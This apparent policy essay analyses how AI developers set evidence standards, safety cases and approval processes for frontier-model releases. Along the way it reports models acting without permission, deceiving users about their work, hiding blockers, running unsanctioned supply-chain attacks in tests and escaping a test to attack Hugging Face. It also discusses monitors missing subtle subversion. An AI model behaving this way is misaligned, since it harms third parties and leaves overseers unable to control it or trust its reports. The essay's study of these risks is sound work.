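If one alarm were enough, the quick tests would support a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, but the trial would block that finding if every test had to raise an alarm. A weighted score would depend mostly on how much the trial was discounted for its age and size. Anthropic applied the safeguards. Its later decision to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning the ability to give meaningful help with known weapons, fits the same approach. This approach seems right to me, but it doesn't establish how much the models actually help, and another trial of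 the same size probably wouldn't either.

### AI research: from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Benchmarks were already insufficient for deciding this about the previous model, Opus 4.5. The blogger dave-engineer (2025) noted that Anthropic had relied on expert judgement and internal surveys for its finding on that model.

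In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The staff knew the work well and had used the model, so their opinion has some value. But all 16 worked at the same company with the same tools, so their answers were not independent. If they all underestimated what better tools could do, asking more staff would have produced the same answer and made it look more certain. They also had an interest in their employer's success. Wildeford considered the company's justification flimsy.

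Anthropic responded by making less depend on the finding. Its policy required a developer whose model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks from misalignment. Anthropic had promised to meet that standard for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 therefore examines harm caused largely by the model's own actions, and puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

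This is a good use of precaution, because the risk of sabotage is examined even if the judgment about the model's research ability is wrong. It doesn't cover every danger of automated research, though. A model that never sabotaged anything could still speed up AI development beyond what people could manage.

By the time of Opus 5.5, Anthropic had replaced the threshold, and it based its finding on the pace of research, in which it had seen no sustained doubling. That measure depends less on opinion about what a model might do than a staff survey does. In November, the company declared that it had met the threshold, and this finding again depended on opinion because it was based partly on a forecast.

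### Findings that rely on an earlier model

Anthropic's other main finding for Opus 5.5, that it fell short of helping to develop novel weapons, relied on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1. The company has used similar comparisons before. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remained low with existing protections. It also argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

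The argument is sensible and saves a lot of testing, but it can fail if the new model is weaker overall and stronger at the one task that matters. Evaluators should therefore compare the models on the tests closest to the threshold.

Errors can also build up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose the first model has a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold unnoticed, and each of three successors adds a 2% chance that a small improvement takes it across, also unnoticed. The chance that the last model has crossed is then about 11%, although every comparison looked safe. A developer can guard against this by doing a full assessment every few models.

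### Cybersecurity: GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI made an initial, precautionary finding for GPT-6 Astra, announcing that preliminary evaluations were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its earlier models had reached only High.

OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

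In this case the precaution proved correct, which is some evidence that OpenAI's early tests were useful. One case can't show how often such warnings would be false. The stronger protections also have a downside for ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

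The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later reported its own results from simulated tests with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set, never did.

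These results are only partly relevant to the Critical finding. To complete such an attack, a model must be able to do it and must go ahead without permission. A very capable model that stayed within its instructions would score zero, so the older models' low scores don't show that they lacked the ability. Because the safeguards were off, the results also can't show how often the released product would carry out such an attack. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation may have influenced the behaviour, but still counted it as a failure to follow instructions.

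### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. The model did worse at staying within its instructions, and on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had decided not to release it.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it was also less reliable when explaining what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

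These changes may be connected. A model trained to push through obstacles has to distinguish an obstacle, such as a broken tool, from a limit, such as a missing permission. If it treats both as problems to get around, the same training could make it more persistent and less likely to respect limits. Evaluators could check this with pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the user has allowed the workaround.

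Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the only public account of how the company weighed the results. She said safety and alignment involve a "trade-off", and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. She also said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the decision as a choice between greater persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

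The reports of her remarks contain no scores, weights, or minimum that the model had to reach. OpenAI evidently can measure these qualities, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. But an outsider can't tell how far the new model fell short, or whether a larger gain in persistence could have made up for the decline.

Jain's two phrases suggest different rules. A "bar" sounds like a minimum for each quality, so that failing one is enough to block release. A "trade-off" sounds more like a weighted score. In an invented example, the rules give different verdicts:

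| | Persistence | Honesty about actions | Respect for scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| New model | 80 | 85 | 84 |

With equal weights, the new model wins by 83 to 80. If honesty and respect for scope each count double, the old model wins by 84 to 83.6. If a model must score at least 88 on each of those two qualities, the new model fails on both, however persistent it is. OpenAI's decision is compatible with either of the last two rules.

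OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception". The release suggests that OpenAI doesn't treat every decline in honesty as a reason to withhold a model. It may have judged this decline smaller than the one in GPT-6.1 Astra, or thought that the new safeguards made up for it. Outsiders would need scores for all three models on the same tests to check either explanation.

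## Setting how strong the evidence must be

OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", so someone at the company must have decided roughly where to set it. Even good tests and a careful finding leave some chance that a model is more dangerous than it looks. Developers would never release anything if they waited for certainty, so they have to choose how much of this risk to accept.

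### Why the cost of a mistake matters

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. Scientists therefore have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

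OpenAI's monitoring rules from August 2026 follow the same reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert suggests a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fairly weak evidence is enough to stop the work because a missed violation could do far more damage than a needless pause, which wastes some time and computing power.

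Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake would be more serious in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. For a frontier model, evaluators might report a 2% chance that it has crossed a threshold, and executives would decide whether 2% is low enough.

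Evaluators should probably work this way where they can, since it shows which part of a decision rests on evidence and which on someone's view of the stakes. But the two can't be fully separated. Rudner had anticipated the reply, and pointed out that a scientist who settles on a probability has already judged the evidence for that number good enough. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same problem at earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions to learn whether dioxin causes cancer, and reported different numbers of tumours. Before there is any probability to report, a pathologist has to decide whether to count borderline slides as cancer. Counting them raises more false alarms, and leaving them out misses more real cancers.

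METR faced a similar choice over how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. It published an estimate for each way of counting and let readers choose. Evaluators can't publish separate estimates for every borderline run in a large test.

### A simple rule for release

Suppose a release brings a benefit B if no severe harm follows and a loss H if it does, and that p is the probability of severe harm. Withholding the model brings neither. The expected value of releasing it is (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive only if

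p < B/(B + H).

If the harm would be 999 times as large as the benefit, the limit is 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

Developers can usually delay a release instead of cancelling it, which makes the limit stricter. Suppose three months of extra work would remove the risk but use up a quarter of the model's useful life. Waiting is then worth 0.75B, so releasing now is better only if p is below 0.25B/(B + H), or 0.025%.

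People can disagree about every quantity in the rule. If a model is only slightly better than one already on sale, the benefit B should include only the improvement. Estimates of the harm H can vary widely. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, but OpenAI also says in its framework that a new biological threat could kill millions of people. With a benefit of $3 billion, the limit is about 1% for a loss of $300 billion and 0.01% for a loss of $30 trillion. The probability is just as uncertain, since in the earlier example of three reassuring tests, the chance that the model had crossed a threshold was 0.9% if the tests were independent and 7.7% if they shared a weakness.

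The benefits and losses also fall on different people, but the rule adds them up regardless of who receives them or whether those people agreed to the risk. Suppose a release earns the company $2 billion and is worth another $8 billion to its users, while a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. If everyone's gains and losses count, the limit on the probability of catastrophe is about 0.1%. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, say $500 billion, so if it considers only its own interests, it will accept any probability below about 0.4%. Someone who will never use the model but could die in the catastrophe gains nothing from the release, so their limit is zero.

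A limit on the risk from each release can also permit a large risk overall. If the industry made 20 releases a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 18%.

The rule still makes some positions harder to defend. A company that accepts a 1% chance of severe harm is treating the harm as at most 99 times as large as the benefit, and others can ask whether it believes that.

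### What clean tests can show

A developer might try to show that the risk is low by running many tests without a failure. If a model fails with probability f on each run, its chance of passing all n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so if there are no failures in n runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%. If users then make a million runs a day, the test results are compatible with 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs aren't enough to show that. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the developer would need about 474 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If the developer retrains the model to fix the problem, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

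Most failures would do little damage, but the few that cause severe harm may still be too many. If one failure in a million led to severe harm, 10,000 failures a day would cause severe harm about every 100 days. To show by testing alone that the chance of severe harm over a year is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 test runs without severe harm for every run its users will make that year. If users make a million runs a day, that is about 1.1 trillion test runs.

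Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the same difficulty in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The target for the most critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They calculated that if all we know about a piece of software is that it has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By that reasoning, 300 clean runs give even odds that the next 300 will be clean, and a product with a million runs a day completes 300 in 26 seconds. They also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems, but doubted that it could show that a system met such a demanding target.

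Even the 3/n limit is optimistic for AI, because it assumes that the runs are independent and represent real use. They may not represent real use if the model recognises tests, or if attackers are among the users, since attackers don't send a random sample of requests. If one wording in ten million gets past a filter, 300 random requests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can keep using it and share it. For misuse, reporting how much skilled effort failed to defeat the safeguards is more informative than the 3/n limit.

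Several safeguards together can support a stronger claim than any one of them. Suppose 300 runs without a failure show that the model fails in at most about 1% of runs, and a monitor catches all of 300 planted failures, which shows that it misses at most about 1% of them. If the monitor is as good at catching real failures as planted ones, no more than about 0.01% of runs should go wrong unnoticed, or 100 a day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes similar layers, with more reliance on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when the company is less sure that a model is aligned. The calculation depends on how closely the planted failures resemble real ones, because a monitor that has learned to catch clumsy attempts may miss subtle ones.

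### The standards developers use

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could occur, describes how well the safeguards address them, and assesses the remaining risk. They also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, but the framework sets no limit on the risk that remains when all the safeguards are in place.

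*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right requirement for any dangerous capability, so the phrase doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. It also objects that OpenAI might accept behavioural tests as enough evidence of alignment, because a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none appeared in testing. The 3/n limit supports this second objection, since a model that misbehaved once in 100,000 runs would pass a 300-run test 99.7% of the time.

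The April 2025 framework set no standard of evidence for Critical models. It called for OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet such a standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it appears not to have published a new version before classing GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

In August, while still evaluating Astra, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had "more evidence of alignment". Help Net Security reports that the company planned to get this evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations. That is a sensible way to learn about a risk before taking it, but the statement does not indicate how much evidence would be enough.

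Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument", but it is more specific about what the argument has to show than about how strong it must be. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For misalignment, it should show that AI systems won't commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

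Anthropic asks for more evidence when the danger is greater, in line with Rudner's view. When sabotage is barely plausible, a fairly simple case based mainly on what the model cannot do may be enough. Once a model can automate research, the developer should meet "very high evidentiary standards", partly because AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence and could have manipulated it. Anthropic's Risk Reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The release rule makes the same comparison, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require numbers.

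A numerical limit would be easier for outsiders to enforce. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss limits on risk itself, such as a cap on the yearly probability of an accident that kills more than a certain number of people. They argue that such limits are a more principled basis for decisions than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about risk, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

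Working backwards from a risk limit shows why caution is needed. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model enables a successful biological attack. Suppose also that ten groups a year would try, and that safeguards stop nine of them from getting any help. The model may then raise the remaining group's chance of success by no more than 0.01 percentage points. In the trial with 153 novices, the rough interval for the models' effect reached 7 points. That is 700 times the permitted increase, so the trial can't show that a model meets the limit. The estimate of ten groups would also be mostly guesswork.

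Even so, the exercise is useful. If intelligence agencies thought there were 100 such groups, or if the safeguards stopped only half of the ten, the developer could work out how much less help the model can be allowed to give. If its standard instead used a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", the developer could learn either fact and leave the standard unchanged.

### Total and marginal risk

The release rule assumes that no catastrophe happens if the developer withholds its model. If there is a probability q that other companies' models cause one anyway, releasing the model changes the probability of catastrophe from q to p, and is better than withholding it if the added risk, p − q, is below about B/H. For a single company making a single decision, this is a good argument for judging marginal risk instead of total risk.

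This reasoning causes trouble when every company uses it. Suppose five companies have similar models, and each applies a limit of 0.1% to the risk its release would add. The first release would create a 1% risk, and each later one would add 0.05 percentage points. Under that limit, no company may release first. But if one releases anyway, the other four can follow, and the total risk rises to 1.2%. Each company can then truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce the risk by only 0.05 points, although the risk would disappear if all five withdrew.

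A developer therefore needs to look at both its marginal risk, which shows how much it can change by acting alone, and the total risk, which shows whether the companies should try to act together. Anthropic says that in its Risk Reports it will assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and will acknowledge when this risk is significant even if the company adds little to the risk from other developers.

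When the industry's total risk is high, Anthropic can still justify a release partly on the grounds that it adds little risk. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The release also needs approval from a higher level. These conditions make the argument harder to use, which is helpful because a company with strong competitors can nearly always make it.

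### Standards that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their standards depend on what other developers do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

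Anthropic used to promise to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now makes two main commitments about models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, delaying if necessary.

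Anthropic argues in its defence that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI has made a related argument for shared rules. OpenAI proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of common thresholds, because a developer that holds back alone may lose ground.

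The defence has some force, but neither of Anthropic's two commitments applies in the situation where the defence is most needed, when Anthropic has no clear lead and just one competitor is careless. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is weaker than a promise. The argument is also convenient for any company that regards itself as the careful one, as most probably do.

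Anthropic's policy requires it to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue when it can't tell what they are doing. Under OpenAI's policy, the same uncertainty should keep safeguards in place, because OpenAI needs good evidence before it may lower them. OpenAI's arrangement seems better in this respect, since developers keep much of their work secret and will often be unsure about each other.

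OpenAI's clause could still let standards fall across the industry. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 90%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 91% and still be more protective. Another company with the same clause could then move from 99% to 92%. Every company could end up close to the least careful one without falling below it. The condition on overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the increase in risk was meaningful.

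*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the clause anyway. Its author doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the competitor, but thinks a promise to announce the change and share evidence is better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, which would help if OpenAI would otherwise call them sufficient.

### Building a small safety case

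If a developer can't prove safety by testing or agree on a number, it can set out its reasons in a safety case for others to check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. When Anthropic published early sketches of AI safety cases in 2024, it said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

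A much smaller one can show how the parts fit together. Suppose a company wants to claim that its staff can use a new coding agent for three months without the agent covertly getting around its safeguards and causing serious damage. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists four claims about subversion that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI, and these would be reasonable support for the company's claim. The evidence in the table is invented.

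| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen training attempts and found none that earned a reward for subversion | Up to 0.15% of attempts could have done so, which is 15,000 in a run of 10 million |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Skilled testers tried for 500 hours without success | The model may have recognised the tests |
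| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | The monitor flagged nothing in 50,000 sessions | The monitor may have missed attempts |
| The monitor could detect the reasoning behind subversion | It caught 95 of 100 planted attempts | Real attempts may be subtler than the planted ones |

The argument links the four claims to the main one. If training didn't reward subversion, there is less reason to expect it. The tests and the record of internal use then check that expectation. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of alerts from the monitor is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected an attempt.

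Suppose the monitor actually catches only half of all attempts. If 50,000 sessions produce no alerts, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.006% of sessions for attempts the monitor can catch, and so 0.012% for all attempts. If staff plan 200,000 sessions over the three months, the company can't rule out 24 attempts, and the monitor would miss about 12 of them.

The case therefore doesn't support the original claim. To try to repair it, the company could collect more evidence about the monitor, or it could limit what the agent can do so that an attempt the monitor missed would be unlikely to cause serious damage. If it limited the agent's permissions and had a second person approve risky changes, it might be able to defend using the agent on ordinary code. It would have a much weaker case for letting the agent edit the monitor's own code. A good safety case often supports a narrower permission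 than the company first wanted.

The case should also specify what would invalidate it. Here, that might be a confirmed attempt that the monitor missed, or a new tool that gave the agent wider access. If either happened, staff could stop using the agent without first arguing about whether the case still held.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases during training. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents it now expects may fall well short of that standard. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 gives more detail and says OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice.

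The case has to cover three kinds of protection. For alignment, staff review the training data and the graders that score the model's attempts, and look for flawed training tasks that would let the model score well by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. For containment, they strengthen the sandbox and the systems around it, attack these continuously to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, they aim to catch all known kinds of misaligned behaviour and set a time limit for responding to urgent alerts. If nobody responds in time, training pauses automatically.

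A staff member who didn't write the case then prepares a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond before senior leaders review the case. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate a case. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how the training produced the behaviour, and the company should publish the conclusions.

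By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI can therefore require stronger evidence as a model gains more access. For example, a weak case for alignment may be enough to run a model in a well-tested sandbox without an internet connection, but not on a customer's computer.

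thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks, presumably because a case can answer everything on its list and still omit the danger that matters. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. That would improve the evidence as well, since attempts should be more common than successful escapes and would give an earlier warning.

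thezvi also quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. In Heelan's view, a company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. No amount of testing could support an absolute guarantee. But he has a point about the burden of proof, because a team that assumes training will continue is likely to ask whether it has found a reason to stop, when it should be asking whether it has enough evidence to go on.

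### Arguing for a decision already made

A developer can write a safety case for whatever it has already decided to do. It chooses the claim, collects the evidence and decides which doubts to mention, while under schedule pressure. Other industries have had this problem. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed important dangers and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

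David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and said that the leading companies weren't nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports Robinson's view that the companies' culture is a more fundamental problem than specific rules or laws. thezvi agrees that culture is essential, since people determined to game a set of rules will find a way. However, OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and pause some of its training, both presumably expensive decisions, so it has at least sometimes acted against its immediate commercial interest.

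The likelihood ratio from the previous section helps show how much the objection matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, and the developer would produce a favourable safety case for 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. A favourable case then lowers that chance only to about 19%, however long and careful the document is. If the developer would produce a favourable case for only 50% of unsafe models, it would lower the chance to about 12%.

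The value of a safety case therefore depends largely on how often the process would reject a bad one. OpenAI's dissent report could help, but a dissenter who works for the same company may share the authors' assumptions or be reluctant to delay a colleague's project. The company could test how well dissenters catch problems by occasionally giving them a case with a serious flaw planted, such as a monitor that nobody had tested on subtle attempts, and recording how often they found it. If they usually missed it, OpenAI would have little reason to feel reassured when they found nothing wrong with a real case.

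## Who signs off and who checks the decision

Someone has to read the dissent report, decide whether its objections matter, and take responsibility for the result. Because no rule settles these decisions, two careful people can read the same evidence and decide differently. The outcome therefore depends partly on who decides.

Under the release rule from the previous section, with the figures used there, a company that considered only its own interests would accept any chance of catastrophe below about 0.4%. If everyone's gains and losses counted, the limit would be about 0.1%. So if evaluators put the chance at 0.2%, someone who answers to shareholders would release the model and someone who answers to the public would hold it back, even if they agreed on every fact.

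A second approval helps only if it is independent. Suppose two approvers would each wrongly pass 20% of unsafe models, and a release needs both approvals. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of unsafe models get through. If the second approver relies on the first one's reading of the tests, 20% still get through.

### Approval inside the companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The 2025 version of the company's policy required them to share with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust any decision to go ahead, along with internal and external feedback. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its board. Under that version, neither body had to approve an ordinary release, so their influence came mostly from the board's power over the chief executive. The current policy requires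 higher-level approval when Anthropic justifies a release partly by how little it adds to the industry's risk.

Outsiders also review some of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and they sometimes disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report, and METR had access to a private version of that report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, though the timing doesn't show that the review influenced that decision.

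OpenAI more clearly separates advising from deciding. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, which the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives more people a chance to object.

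The committee gained firmer authority when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee answers to OpenAI's nonprofit parent and can halt a release even if the company's thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls safety and security "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived". The group argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Employees had decided how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial fix. A committee that reviewed only public releases would have missed all these decisions.

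OpenAI now requires separate safety reviews before internal use and before external release. Each approval makes the next refusal harder, because by then teams have built plans around the model. OpenAI still refused GPT-6.1 Astra at the last stage, so this pressure doesn't always prevent a refusal.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal committees decide whether to release a model that has reached a critical level. Staff write a safety case, and the model can go on general release only after a suitable governance body, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council, finds the case adequate. Sharing responsibility makes it harder for one executive to push a release through, but it can also leave nobody clearly answerable for a mistake.

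Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) has senior leaders approve a model's safeguards and decide whether to launch it. Before they do, the team that tests the model reports any result above a critical threshold to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice-president responsible for developing that same model.

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule or object | Main written record |
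|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; outside reviewers can publish objections | System card and Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, system card |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Internal governance bodies | No separate body named | Safety case and model card |
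| Amazon | The testing team | Senior leaders | No separate body named | Evaluation reports and service card |

Even a clear chain of approval leaves its members a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues (December 2025), rated twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a systematic search for unknown risks, and a capability level at which development would pause. Without a set level for pausing, the approvers can decide to continue whatever the test results are.

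### How long outside testers get

OpenAI invites outsiders to check its models. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The developer decides how much access these testers get before release, which may be none, less than a week, or more than 20 working days.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes the reply from Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's preparedness chief, that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can run tests faster, but it helps less when the first results look strange and someone has to design a new test.

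Suppose a team needs two days to set up a model, one day to run 1,000 attempts, and four days to read the suspicious ones. A five-day window leaves two days for reading, so the team reads only half of them. If the model cheated successfully in 40 attempts, the team will probably count about 20 of those as honest successes. That adds only two percentage points to the overall success rate, but if all 20 are among the 100 attempts at the hardest tasks, which matter most near a threshold, the success rate on those tasks will be 20 points too high.

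Longer windows also have drawbacks, because the developer's staff have to supervise the visitors and a late finding can delay a launch. Outsiders can also finish on time but publish too late to be useful. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes a pilot by METR and the safety non-profit Redwood Research from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They published on 22 October, ten weeks after finishing, and their findings covered the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI had been expanding that system during the review.

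### The September pledges

Embedding is meant to reduce this problem by putting evaluators inside the company before a release is near. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk directly to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which a test of the finished model can't show.

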